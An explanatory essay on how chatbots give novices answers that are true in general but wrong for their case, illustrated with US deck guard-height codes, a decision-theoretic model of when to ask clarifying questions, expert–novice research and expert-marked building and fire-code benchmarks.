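# Can novices rely on language models for expert knowledge? Missing context and answers that are wrong for the case

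## How a true answer can be wrong for the case

Language models are the AI systems, trained on text, that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them questions that used to go to architects, engineers, lawyers and doctors. Many of these people are novices, with no training or practice in the field they are asking about, even if they are skilled in another, like a surgeon asking about a retaining wall. Professional knowledge consists largely of rules that apply only under certain conditions. A model can state such a rule correctly even though it doesn't apply to the asker's building, town or body, because the question left out a fact on which the answer depends.

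### One question, several right answers

Suppose a homeowner in the United States asks a chatbot, "How high must my deck railing be?" The answer is in a building code, and most American building codes are based on model texts published every three years by the International Code Council, an association of building officials and others in the trade. The International Code Council's *2024 International Residential Code* (2024), or IRC, covers one- and two-family houses and townhouses of up to three stories. The International Building Code, or IBC, covers larger buildings and single-family houses with more than three stories. Neither text is law until a state, county or city enacts it, and the enacting body may change it.

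The codes use the term "guard" for what the homeowner calls a railing, which is a barrier along the open edge of a raised surface that keeps people from falling off.

| The deck | Code and edition | Minimum guard height |
|---|---|---|
| Two-story house, deck 24 inches above level ground | IRC 2024, R321.1.1 | No guard needed |
| Two-story house, deck 5 feet above the ground | IRC 2024, R321.1.2 | 36 inches |
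| Four-story house, deck 5 feet above the ground | IBC 2021 and 2024, 1015.3 | 42 inches |
| Apartment building, shared deck 5 feet above the ground | IBC 2021 and 2024, 1015.3 | 42 inches |
| Two-story house in California, deck 5 feet above the ground | California Residential Code 2025, R321 | 42 inches |

The deck needs a guard if it is more than 30 inches above the floor or ground below at any point within 36 inches of its edge. This rule appears in the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-51-0312*, which adopts the 2021 IRC into state law, and the threshold is the same in the 2024 IRC and the IBC. The 2024 IRC sets the guard height at 36 inches for porches, balconies and landings, according to the text reproduced in the Washington State Building Code Council's *Lofts and Sleeping Lofts proposed changes* (2025).

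The IBC's default is 42 inches, as in the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-50-1015*, with exceptions for some buildings. The state's fire code repeats the section in the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-54A-1015*, which allows 36 inches for houses of up to three stories, and for apartments in buildings of that size if the apartment has its own separate way out. The four-story house is too tall to qualify, and the shared deck doesn't qualify because it belongs to no single apartment.

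California keeps the 30-inch threshold for requiring a guard but raises the guard's required height from 36 inches to 42. Humboldt County's *Guards and Window Fall Protection*, a copy of the state's residential rule with the section numbers of the 2025 edition, gives the 42-inch height for an ordinary house. Corada's *Section 1015 Guards*, a copy of the 2025 California Building Code, gives the same height for bigger buildings and has no exception that would allow 36 inches on a level deck.

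Codes also differ in how they measure the drop. A deck's edge might be 28 inches above a lawn that slopes away, so that two feet out the lawn is 32 inches below the deck. The model code requires a guard on this deck. Fine Homebuilding's *Guardrails vs. Handrails* explains that the 36-inch measurement was added to the code for decks like this one, which are low at the edge but built on a slope. Minnesota Administrative Rules' *Section R312, Guards and Window Fall Protection*, in its March 2024 text, omits the horizontal measurement. The South Carolina Code of Regulations' *IRC R312.1.1 Where required*, from the same month, has a slope test that applies only where the ground falls more than 3 inches in 12, and this lawn falls 2 in 12. On a plain reading, neither state requires a guard on this deck.

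### Deciding facts and the questions that omit them

Deciding facts are facts about the case that change which answer is right. Here they are the drop, the type of building, the place and the edition. They belong to the wider situational context, which is everything particular to the asker's case. Most of that context does not affect the answer. For example, the height of the guard does not depend on the species of timber or on whether the deck stands 5 feet up or 9.

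Whether a fact decides can also depend on the other facts. In California the type of building drops out, because a level deck more than 30 inches up needs 42 inches on a house and on an apartment block alike. And if the deck stands 24 inches above flat ground, none of the codes in the table calls for a guard, so the homeowner could stop there. (A homeowner who builds one anyway still has to make it strong enough to lean on, as Fine Homebuilding notes, but the minimum height does not apply.)

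The homeowner's question is underspecified. Its meaning is clear, but it leaves out at least one deciding fact. *QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether models can ask for missing information, defines a problem as a target variable, some known values and the constraints that link them. The problem is underspecified if and only if the target's value "cannot be inferred from the given information". Here the target is the minimum height, the constraints are the code sections, and almost no values are known. *QuestBench* includes only problems that one more value would solve, but the railing question can need three or four. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that models have more trouble picking the right missing facts to ask for than noticing that something is missing.

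An ambiguous question differs from an underspecified one in that it has more than one reading, so it is unclear what the person is asking. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with a question about the weather in Pittsburgh. Without "in Pittsburgh", the question is underspecified, because the intent is still clear but nobody can look up the answer.

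The railing question is also ambiguous. "Railing" can mean the guard along the edge or the handrail that people grip on the stairs, and the International Code Council's *2024 IRC Code and Commentary* lists separate sections for the two. Someone who meant the handrail needs a different number, which the City of South San Francisco's *Stair/Porch Repair* handout gives as 34 to 38 inches above the front edge of the step. The homeowner can clear up the ambiguity by saying which railing they meant, but they may not know which edition of which code their county enforces, so somebody will have to find out.

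### Misapplied answers and false ones

Suppose the chatbot replies "36 inches." That is correct for a deck more than 30 inches above the ground, on a house of up to three stories, in a place that has not changed the model code's height. The homeowner mentioned none of these conditions. Each is a default assumption, a value the chatbot fills in without saying so when the user has not given a deciding fact. The assumptions may all hold for a house in Ohio, in which case the short answer does no harm. But if the house is in Sacramento, the reply is a misapplied answer, one that is true for some cases but not for this one.

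Novices are usually advised to check what a chatbot tells them, which works much better on false answers than on true answers that are wrong for the case. If the chatbot says that the IRC requires 40 inches, or cites an invented section number, a homeowner who looks it up will not find it. A homeowner in Sacramento who looks up the 36 inches will find it in the official text of the model code, and will become more confident in a railing that is six inches too low.

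Checking can also make a correct answer look wrong. In the 2021 IRC, the height rule is R312.1.2. The 2024 edition moved it to R321.1.2 and used R312 for minimum room areas. A homeowner who looks up a correct 2021 citation in the 2024 edition will find the section on room areas, and could reasonably conclude that the chatbot made the reference up.

Summaries written by people can also lead readers to misapply a rule. The 2024 IBC added a new exception for guards in apartments and houses, and the International Code Council's *2024 IBC Significant Changes* (2023) lists its conditions. The guard may be 36 inches high if the drop is no more than 25 feet and the edge is inside the heated or cooled interior of the home. The City of Denison's *Significant Changes in the 2024 International Building Code*, a Texas city's summary for its residents, includes the 25-foot limit but omits the interior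 requirement. The shortened rule is correct for an indoor landing, but an apartment owner planning a balcony would read it as permission for a 36-inch guard, which this exception does not give.

A model can't always avoid this problem by defaulting to the strictest figure. That mostly works on a level deck, though a higher guard uses more timber and blocks some of the view. It fails on the stairs down to the garden. Where the top of the stair guard doubles as the handrail, the IRC requires a height of 34 to 38 inches, so a 42-inch guard would break the rule.

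The model can avoid guessing with two other kinds of reply. It can ask a clarifying question about a deciding fact, such as the state or the drop. It can also give a conditional answer, which covers several cases, much as the table above does, and leaves users to find the one that matches theirs.

### Four places where error can enter

When a homeowner ends up with the wrong railing, the fault may have entered at any of four points:

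- The question lacks a deciding fact. A homeowner in Sacramento asks about "my deck" without naming the state, and the reply is 36 inches.
- The model lacks the rule or misstates it. Asked outright for California's minimum, it gives 36 inches.
- The model has the fact but does not use it. The homeowner mentions Sacramento at the start of a long message about joists and stain, and the reply is 36 inches, although the same model gives 42 when somebody asks only for the California rule.
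- The reader chooses or applies the answer wrongly. The reply explains the 30-inch trigger correctly, and the homeowner measures the drop at the edge of the deck and misses the slope beyond it.

The first three failures produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires changing one thing and asking again. If naming the state corrects the answer, the question was at fault. If it does not, asking for the California rule by itself shows whether the model can state it. Neither test detects a wrong choice by the reader, because the reply may have been correct. Finding that failure requires a study of people acting on the answers they get. Many evaluations check for only one of these failures, so a model can score well on knowledge of the rules while people who rely on it still build many railings incorrectly.

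Fixing one fault can also move the error to a later step. A conditional answer covers the fact missing from the question, but the homeowner must then work out which row of the table applies, which takes some of the knowledge they lacked in the first place. A clarifying question about "occupancy group", the IBC's term for the type of use, has the same drawback. A contractor in Sacramento could easily handle either reply, and would probably have questioned the 36-inch figure anyway.

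### Why building rules are a hard case

Building codes suit this kind of inquiry in one respect. The International Code Council lets anyone read them online for free, and many of the rules specify a number that an expert can mark right or wrong. Expert-marked tests can measure how often models get those numbers right, but several difficulties would remain even if they did.

Whether an answer fits a case depends first on place and date. Oklahoma enforced the 2018 IRC until September 14, 2026, when the Oklahoma Uniform Building Code Commission's *International Residential Code, 2024 Edition* took effect, so an answer that was correct in August could be out of date by October. In California, the applicable standards depend on the day the owner applies for the permit. The California Building Standards Commission's *2025 Title 24, Part 2.5, California Residential Code* (2026) cites a state law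 that limits officials to the standards in force on that day. California's cities and counties may also set stricter standards where local climate, geology or terrain makes them reasonably necessary, according to the same commission's *2019 CA Residential Supplement* (2021).

For some questions the model code contains no number. Its table of climatic and geographic criteria has blanks for values such as snow load, wind speed and frost depth, which each jurisdiction (the place or authority whose rules apply) fills in. Wind exposure and flood hazard can differ between two sites in one town. The Code Council's commentary suggests that designers and builders get the adopting ordinance for every jurisdiction they work in, because the values often appear there and not in the printed code, but few homeowners will know that such an ordinance exists.

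Rules also refer to one another and overlap. The IRC refers readers to the IBC for accessibility and engineered structures, and to a separate code for pools and spas. A local ordinance published by eCode360 sets the minimum guard height at 30 inches, a figure not in the table above. The ordinance uses the wording of the model property maintenance code, which covers the upkeep of existing buildings, so the answer also depends on whether the deck is old or new.

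The code's language can also cause trouble. The preface to the 2024 IRC advises reading the chapter of definitions partly because "the user may not be aware that a term is defined". But according to the thread *Collaborative exercise on IRC Section R321.1.1 defining “open walking surface”*, on a discussion site for people who work with codes, the IRC never defines "walking surface". This leaves open how to treat a deck with a bench built along its edge. If the bench counts as a walking surface, the guard's height is measured from the seat, so a 36-inch guard behind an 18-inch bench is only 18 inches high, half of what it should be.

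A building official settles such points, and officials differ. In another thread on the same site, *guard height R-2*, practitioners argue over a private porch that residents can reach only from inside their apartment. One thinks the exception covers the porch, so the required height is 36 inches. Another, who knows the history of the clause, replies that if residents must cross a common area to reach the street, any exterior guard on their apartment must be 42 inches high. The first expects that three building officials would probably give "three different answers". The official may also approve a design that the code does not specifically address, if it meets the code's intent. The answer for that porch therefore depends on how the official reads the exception, which the owner could not have included in the question because the official had not yet ruled.

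## Theory: which facts decide an answer, and why novices leave them out

### Counting the missing facts

The porch owner could not have supplied the official's ruling, but most railing questions lack only facts that somebody could look up or measure. *QuestBench* offers a way to count these missing facts. Suppose Janet had some eggs and ate one, and we want to know how many she has now. The three variables are the eggs at the start, the eggs eaten and the eggs left. The one constraint is that the eggs left equal the eggs at the start minus the eggs eaten. The known value is the one egg eaten, and the target is the number left. The only other fact needed to work out the target is how many eggs Janet started with.

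A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values fixes the target, whatever those values are. The starting number is therefore a sufficient set by itself. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* extends the idea to problems that need several values together, and uses k for the size of the smallest sufficient set, which is 1 in Janet's problem.

The count k is for the worst case. Suppose a player in a guessing game knows that an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills ends the game if the animal is a shark. If it is a penguin, the player must also ask whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers, so k is 3.

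A simplified version of the railing question has three unknown variables: whether the drop is more than 30 inches, whether the building is a house of up to three stories or something larger, and whether it is in California or in a place that uses the model codes unchanged. It can omit the code edition because the 2021 and 2024 texts give the same heights for an open deck. The target is the minimum height, which may be 36 inches, 42 inches or none.

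No single fact is sufficient. The drop comes closest, because a low enough deck needs no guard anywhere, but a high deck could still need either height. Pairs of facts fail too:

| Facts learned | A case they leave open |
|---|---|
| Drop and building | A high deck on a two-story house needs 42 inches in California and 36 elsewhere |
| Drop and place | A high deck outside California needs 36 inches on a two-story house and 42 on an apartment block |
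| Building and place | Any deck, because a low one needs no guard |

All three together always settle the height, so k is 3.

The facts a homeowner volunteers can lower k by different amounts. "It's a two-story house" lowers k to 2. "I'm in Sacramento" lowers it to 1, because in California the type of building no longer matters. "It's 24 inches above flat ground" lowers k to 0, so the model can answer at once. A homeowner who doesn't know the rules can't tell which of these facts lowers k the most.

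The same reasoning suggests that a model should ask about the drop first, since the reply alone may decide the answer. It should then ask about the place, and about the building only if the house is outside California. *QuestBench* points out that a problem with k missing facts becomes a problem with one missing fact after k − 1 questions. A model that can't identify the last missing fact will therefore fail on problems with more missing facts.

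If the language model doesn't ask, its default assumption can persist through a long conversation. If it assumed that the model building code applied when the homeowner asked about the deck, it will probably assume the same for the stairs. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* adds that an ambiguous request contains its possible readings, whereas nothing in the wording of an underspecified request shows what is missing.

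The formal account has limits, some of which the same paper acknowledges. It assumes that the rules are complete, that a sufficient set exists and that every question is equally easy to answer. In practice, a novice can name the state in a second, but measuring a slope requires a tape measure and some care, and finding out how an official reads an exception may take weeks.

### When a question beats an answer

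Suppose the homeowner has said that the house has two stories and the deck is 5 feet up. The only missing fact is where the house is. The model can answer "36 inches" or ask which state the house is in.

Let p be the probability that the default assumption fits the case, L the loss from a misapplied answer, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. A model that answers at once causes no loss with probability p and a loss of L with probability 1 − p, so the average loss is (1 − p)L. A model that asks causes a loss of c every time. Asking is better when

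(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the default fits 80% of the people who ask, rebuilding a railing costs $1,000, and answering a question takes $5 worth of the homeowner's time and patience. Answering at once loses $200 on average, while asking loses $5. The model should ask unless p is above 1 − c/L, which here is 99.5%, so even a model that is 99% sure of the place should ask. If the question is instead about wood stain, and an answer that doesn't fit wastes a $20 can, answering at once loses $4 on average with the same p. That is less than the $5 lost by asking, so the model should answer.

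A model that asked only when its confidence fell below 90% would make the wrong decision about whether to ask in the stain example, and also in the railing example if it were 99% sure of the place. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise fixed thresholds for this reason and use a more general rule from 1960s decision theory. The rule compares the expected result of the best choice now with the expected result of the best choice after hearing the reply, and recommends asking if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking. In the railing example the difference is exactly (1 − p)L. They tested the rule on a mixture of two guessing tasks, with 1 point for picking the right animal out of 100 and 10 points for picking the right disease out of 15. With 0.01 points deducted per question, the rule scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold they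 found.

Dong and colleagues could set the stakes, L, themselves. A chatbot has to guess them, because the same sentence about a railing may come from someone who is idly curious or from someone who has already cut the posts.

When k is 2 or more, a model that weighs its questions one at a time can stop asking too early. For example, the 2024 IBC's exception for 36-inch apartment guards has a 25-foot limit and an interior requirement. Suppose the owner mentions neither condition, each has an even chance of holding, and a guard that is too low is far worse than one that is needlessly high. The safe answer is then 42 inches. Learning only one of the facts never changes that answer, because even if one condition holds, the other fails half the time. So neither question seems worth asking on its own, although asking both would let a quarter of owners build the lower guard. Dong and colleagues'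 method looks only one question ahead, so it would miss this unless it found a single question that covered both conditions.

The simple rule also assumes that no one corrects a misapplied answer before it does its full damage. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, drop that assumption and let the user correct the assistant after it has answered. They find that when corrections take little effort, asking first often brings no benefit over answering and waiting for a complaint. Their users were language models that played a person and knew what that person had meant, so they could recognise a wrong answer. The homeowner knows they want a legal railing but can't tell that a 36-inch one isn't legal, so they wouldn't know to correct the answer.

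To add this to the calculation, let r be the chance that the asker notices a misapplied answer and d the cost of correcting it in the conversation. The average loss from answering at once is now (1 − p)(rd + (1 − r)L). If d is $5, the loss is about $3 for a contractor who would notice 99% of the time, which is less than the cost of the question, and about $190 for a homeowner who would notice 5% of the time. The best reply therefore depends on who is asking, and the model often lacks that information.

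Novices can also answer a question wrongly. If they misreport the fact with probability e, and every misreport leads to a misapplied answer, asking is better than guessing only when (1 − p − e)L > c. Few people get the state they live in wrong. But if the missing fact is the drop and one homeowner in five measures it at the wrong point, e is 20%. With p still at 80%, asking is then right no more often than guessing and costs $5 more.

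### Why a conditional answer may fail a novice

A conditional answer avoids the delay of asking a question, but the reader has to pick the branch that fits their case. Let b be the chance that the reader picks the right branch and h the loss from reading the longer reply. The average loss is h + (1 − b)L. If nobody would correct a wrong answer, the conditional answer beats the default only when b is greater than p + h/L, so the reader must be more likely to pick the right branch than the model is to guess correctly.

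Four replies to the two-story homeowner show how much the wording matters. The figures are as before, with $5 for reading, and California is treated as the only place whose rules differ from the model code.

| Reply | Average loss, homeowner | Average loss, contractor |
|---|---|---|
| "36 inches" | $190 | $3 |
| "Which state is the house in?" | $5 | $5 |
| "36 inches, or 42 in California" | $15 (b = 99%) | $15 (b = 99%) |
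| "36 inches, unless your jurisdiction has amended the guard height" | $205 (b = 80%) | $15 (b = 99%) |

The last reply is the most careful of the four but the worst for the homeowner. A homeowner who doesn't know whether their jurisdiction has amended the code will probably take the first number, and will be right exactly as often as the default was. A cautious reader might instead respond to the warning by calling the building department, which would raise b. The third reply does better because homeowners know whether they live in California, but many places amend the code, and a reply that named them all would be very long.

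People face a similar choice in conversation between answering and asking a question first, and they seem to choose sensibly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer was after. When the bartender didn't know the customer's taste, participants tended to list everything if the list was short and to ask what the customer wanted if it was long.

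In a second experiment, 118 participants rated how likely they were to ask a question before carrying out a friend's request, such as getting a pot from one of several closed cabinets or breaking down a door with a sledgehammer. Any uncertainty about what the friend meant raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. The rating rose by about 4 points when a mistake would have serious consequences.

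Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the first experiment with a model in which people ask when they stand to lose a lot by acting without full information. The model assumes that giving the full list takes effort but always meets the listener's need. That is reasonable in a bar, where customers know what they like to drink. But a homeowner who gets a full list of guard heights may not know which one applies to them, and the model of the bartender's choice between listing and asking doesn't account for that.

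### What novices notice in a problem

Novices leave out some deciding facts because a human expert would already know them. A builder standing on the deck doesn't need to be told which state it is in, so someone used to asking builders may not think to tell a chatbot. *QuestBench* mentions that users may not know what information the model lacks or what information the task requires. Knowing what a task requires is part of expertise, and psychologists were studying it in physics students decades before chatbots existed.

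The best-known study is *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981). They asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates sorted mostly by what was in the problem, with piles such as "blocks on inclined planes". The doctoral students sorted by the physical law used to solve the problem, such as conservation of energy, and grouped problems that looked nothing alike. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

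For a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems that would sort differently by the objects in them than by the laws needed to solve them. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. One novice grouped four problems because each had a block hanging down, although two were solved using forces and two using energy. He also labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because they were worded in terms of energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. This is very close to a misapplied answer, because he chose a true law that the wording suggested but that was wrong for the case.

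They then gave two experts and two novices three minutes each to say everything they could about a type of problem. One novice, talking about inclined planes, mentioned the angle, the block's mass and height, and the friction, and got to a law of physics only at the end. An expert started with the laws and said when each of them applies. The novice knew many facts that could matter, but hadn't connected them to the choice of which law to apply.

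The last study asked two physicists and two novices, both of whom had earned an A in mechanics, which features of a problem had led them to their approach. The novices named features mentioned in the text, such as friction and gravity. The physicists named features they had inferred from the text, such as "no external forces" or a "before and after situation". Chi and colleagues call these inferred features second-order features. When eight novices and eight experts circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, both groups circled mostly the same words, and the experts circled fewer, so missing vocabulary doesn't explain the difference.

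If homeowners are like these students, they will describe their decks by what they can see. A typical question might mention cedar boards, a hot tub and a height of 5 feet, but not whether the apartment has its own way out, because only someone who knows the exception would see that as a feature of the deck. Their questions may well be long and still lack the deciding fact.

This is an extrapolation, because the students had complete problems in front of them and did not have to choose what to include. They had also studied the subject for a semester, so somebody with no training might do worse. The last two studies relied on very few people, but Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, describes a "plethora" of follow-up studies of the basic finding inside and outside physics. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using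 categorization task*, gave a sorting task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each.

In *Situational Knowledge in Physics*, Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (2002) use "situational knowledge" to mean what people know about types of situation before they meet a particular problem, including when a procedure applies. To study this knowledge, they showed six experts and twelve first-year students a formula from electrodynamics with a keyword and asked for two different situations in which the formula would be useful. Half of the students had good grades and half had poor ones.

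Asking for two different situations is close to asking for a deciding fact, because a relevant difference changes the physics or the method. People who were better at physics found a relevant difference more often. A weak student described two arrangements of electric charges that differed only in the relative size and sign of the charges, which didn't change the method. Students also used more of their sentences to state the problem's goal (12 to 13%, compared with 4 to 5% for experts). A homeowner who asks only "How high?" is also focusing on the unknown.

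Chi and colleagues thought that novices know enough about the situations but lack methods for solving the problems, whereas Savelsbergh and colleagues found that the weaker students' knowledge of the situations was itself fragmented. If novices can describe their case and lack only the rule, a model can give them most of what they need by stating the rule and when it applies. If they can't describe their case coherently, the model has to help with that first, probably by asking about one concrete thing at a time.

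### Rules for beginners

Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus's model of skill suggests why a bare number appeals to a beginner. In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004), novices start with rules about features they can recognise without experience. For example, a learner driver shifts to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10. The rule works on a flat road, but the car stalls on a hill or under a heavy load. "Put up a 36-inch guard" is the same sort of rule, and the homeowner can follow it perfectly with a tape measure.

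In the later stages, learners begin to use features they know only from experience, such as the sound of a straining engine. Then they learn to pick out what matters in a situation, first by deliberate choice and later without effort. Experts see at once what to do. On this account, a beginner omits a deciding fact because the skill of judging which facts matter comes two stages later, not because of carelessness.

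The evidence for the stages is weaker than the evidence from the sorting studies. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, built the model from performers' descriptions of learning, pilot interviews and instruction manuals. They defend this choice by arguing that laboratories remove the familiar context that skill depends on. They cite research in which judges followed published guidelines when they knew they were in an experiment, but relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers in court.

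They do cite one experiment that bears on conditional answers, in which 24 people chose which items to turn over to check an if-then rule. Seven chose correctly when the rule linked arbitrary symbols, and 22 did when a logically identical rule covered the stamps that sealed envelopes needed. A condition such as "if the deck is more than 30 inches above grade" is probably like the envelope rule to a contractor, but may be closer to the symbol rule for a homeowner.

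### Can text carry the rest?

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can say. This tacit knowledge is what a practitioner can do or notice but has not put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins found some of the best evidence for it in the 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. Those that had only the published papers failed, and those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

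The strongest version of the argument is that no amount of writing could close the gap. A rule applies under certain conditions, so somebody has to judge whether they hold. Another rule could guide that judgment, but it would have its own conditions, and at some point a person has to apply a rule without a further rule to help. Dreyfus adds that there are more situations than anyone can name, so no teacher can list them all for a learner. Following Polanyi, he also holds that a maxim such as "attack a weakened king's side" helps only someone who already understands chess well enough to recognise a weakened king's side.

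Collins later argued that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and that people acquire it only by taking part in that community. A plausible example from building practice is whether a built-in bench counts as a walking surface. That depends on what officials and builders have come to accept, so the homeowner could read the whole code and still not know.

The Dreyfus model gives less support than it seems to for the conclusion that a language model, which learns from text, can't have this knowledge either.

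Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe expertise as recognition that develops from a great many examples, and a language model also learns from examples. They concede that no argument in principle rules out the brain storing this knowledge as abstract rules, but they see no experimental evidence that it does. The limit applies more clearly to the reader than to the model, because the homeowner receives whatever the model has learned as text and still has to apply it.

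The opposing view is that much of this knowledge is only unstated, and that experts could say it if asked the right questions. Savelsbergh and colleagues mention chicken sexing, telling male chicks from female ones, which is often cited as a skill that nobody can explain. Research from 1987 found that explicit instruction about which features to look for was effective. The physicists in the sorting research named second-order features when asked, and Chi and colleagues turned most of what the physicists said about inclined planes into if-then rules. Medicine has gone further, with decision trees in guidelines and textbooks that set out which findings to check and in what order. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* uses these trees as test material.

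The evidence does not all support one side. Savelsbergh and colleagues contrast chicken sexing with physics, where the features that matter are second-order and a learner needs background knowledge to find them. Chi and colleagues recorded that an expert saw a problem as having "no external forces", but they had to infer which words led the expert to see it that way, and they call such inferences speculative. On the other side, Dreyfus reports that a chess master held his own against a slightly weaker one at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out to him. This shows that he could play without deliberating, but not that he would have been unable to explain his moves afterwards.

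The two views lead to different predictions about novices who use models. If the missing knowledge is only unstated, novices should catch up with practitioners once the model asks for every deciding fact in words they understand. A homeowner told to "measure from the lowest ground within three feet of the edge" should then do about as well as an inspector. Progress would come from getting experts to state the conditions their answers depend on.

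If the knowledge is tacit in the strong sense, better questions should help only up to a point. Novices would still misreport features they can't recognise, such as whether a post is sound, and practitioners would get more useful answers from the same model. Practice or an expert on site would narrow this gap much more than a better-written reply would. A photograph might help when the novice can see a feature but wouldn't think to describe it, though the novice would still have to photograph the right post.

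The railing question has facts of both kinds. Homeowners know their state and can count stories. They just don't know that these facts matter, and one plain question would tell them. They need a little instruction to determine the slope. A contractor learns from years of inspections in one town whether the local official will count the bench as a walking surface, and a model could do little more than tell the homeowner to call and ask.

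## Expert-marked tests on building, fire and engineering questions

Homeowners leave out facts that affect the answer, but some of the wrong answers they get may come from gaps in the model's knowledge of the rules. A test can separate the two causes by including all the relevant facts in the question and marking the model's answer against an expert's.

### An exam that supplies the case

In *Could ChatGPT become an architect?*, Brian Potter (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, a practice version of the exam that American architects must pass to get a license. The practice exam has 490 questions in six sections. Potter asked only the 222 that didn't need a drawing, chart or table, because ChatGPT could take only text at the time.

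GPT-4 got 156 of them right, or 70%. The pass mark changes from year to year, so the exam board publishes a range for each section. GPT-4 scored above the range in three sections and within it in the other three. Potter expected it to do worse on the questions he had left out, because it seemed weakest at spatial reasoning. He also couldn't rule out that some of the questions were in GPT-4's training data.

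One of its wrong answers was about a two-inch drainpipe that has to pass through a steel beam. The architect wants to disturb the structure as little as possible, and can put the hole at the end of the beam, in the middle, or a quarter of the way along. The beam is a wide flange, which has a cross-section like a capital I. The hole goes through the web, the vertical plate that joins the horizontal flanges at the top and bottom.

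A loaded beam has to resist bending, which squeezes the top and stretches the bottom, and shear, which tends to slide one slice of the beam past the next. Suppose the beam has length L, rests on its two ends and carries an even load of w per foot. At a distance x from the nearer end,

bending = wx(L − x)/2

shear = w(L/2 − x)

Bending is greatest in the middle, where shear is zero, and the reverse is true at the ends. A quarter of the way along, bending is three-quarters of its maximum and shear is half of its maximum. GPT-4's answer gave the quarter point as a compromise between the two.

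The right answer is the middle. The flanges carry nearly all the bending and the web carries the shear, so a hole in the web does the least harm where there is no shear, however large the bending is. Potter attributes the mistake to a missing "physical intuition". The question gave the type of beam and its supports, so GPT-4 had all the facts it needed about the case. It either lacked the knowledge of what flanges do or failed to apply it. Asking it directly which part of a wide-flange beam resists bending would have distinguished these two explanations.

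Other mistakes were matters of judgment. In one question, the plumbing drawings show floor drains, the architect's drawings don't, and the contractor pours the concrete without the drains. GPT-4 answered that the contractor should have checked both sets of drawings, but that the owner should pay for cutting the slab. In the answer key, the contractor pays. On some questions about running a practice, however, Potter thought GPT-4's answer was as good as the official one.

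Potter's most useful point for novices is that an exam question describes the scenario and usually lists the possible answers, which helps the model identify what kind of answer is needed. With real questions about buildings, nobody knows the answer in advance. One sample question is about what hardware to specify for an exit door on a clinic with an occupant load of 100. Its writer knew that the use of the building and the number of people in it affect the answer, and included both. The clinic's owner might just ask what lock to put on the back door. GPT-4's score of 70% therefore applies to people who can already write the question as an architect would.

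Researchers have since built larger tests for the building trades. *MMArch* (2026), which tests models on figures from the technical literature, sorts the earlier tests into three groups. The first tests whether models can read drawings. The second tests professional knowledge and the use of documents, and includes AECBench, which covers building codes in text. The third tests agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. For example, *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) has agents work across the many sheets of a project's drawings. None of the three groups focuses on questions that leave out a deciding fact.

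### Hong Kong's fire code, with and without Hong Kong

One test did remove such a fact. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, tested 12 models on Hong Kong's Code of Practice for Fire Safety in Buildings 2011. They used GPT-5 to draft questions in the style of the local architects' exam. Three Hong Kong practitioners, two architects and a fire engineer, checked and corrected the drafts. Two of the three read each question, and the team kept it only if both thought it valid. The final set has 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions.

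Each model answered the multiple-choice questions under two prompts. One said the question was about Hong Kong's fire code and gave the code's title. The other only asked for the most appropriate option. Every prompt for the open questions named the code. Experts marked four models' answers to the open questions, including answers from one model in two modes.

| Model | Multiple choice, code named | Multiple choice, code not named | Open answers, code named (average mark) |
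|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 90% | 83.75% | Not marked |
| Gemini 3, thinking mode | 89.25% | 86% | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 81.25% | 66 |
| DeepSeek, non-thinking mode | 80.75% | 80.75% | Not marked |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 78.75% | 58 |
| Qwen Plus | 79.5% | 81.75% | Not marked |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 75.5% | 73% | 57 |

Qiu and colleagues tested 12 models, two of them both with and without a thinking mode, which gave 14 pairs of multiple-choice scores. When the prompt left out Hong Kong, 12 of the 14 scores fell, and the average dropped from 80.3% to 77.8%. Naming Hong Kong therefore removed about one error in nine.

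Grok-4 gained the most from the name, giving 40 wrong answers instead of 65. Qiu and colleagues think web search may have helped it get the top score, and searching is easier with the title of the right document. Most of the other gaps are small enough to be partly due to chance. A gap of two or three percentage points is 8 to 12 questions out of 400, and a model at its default settings can answer the same question differently on a second run.

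The test removed very little context, so these numbers are weak evidence that missing context is a minor problem. For many of the questions, the right answer probably doesn't depend on the location. In one, an office tenant wants people to escape through a storeroom that holds paper and solvents and is usually locked. The right option is to route them around it. The other three keep the route and add signs, access control or a wider door, and it is hard to imagine a fire code preferring any of them.

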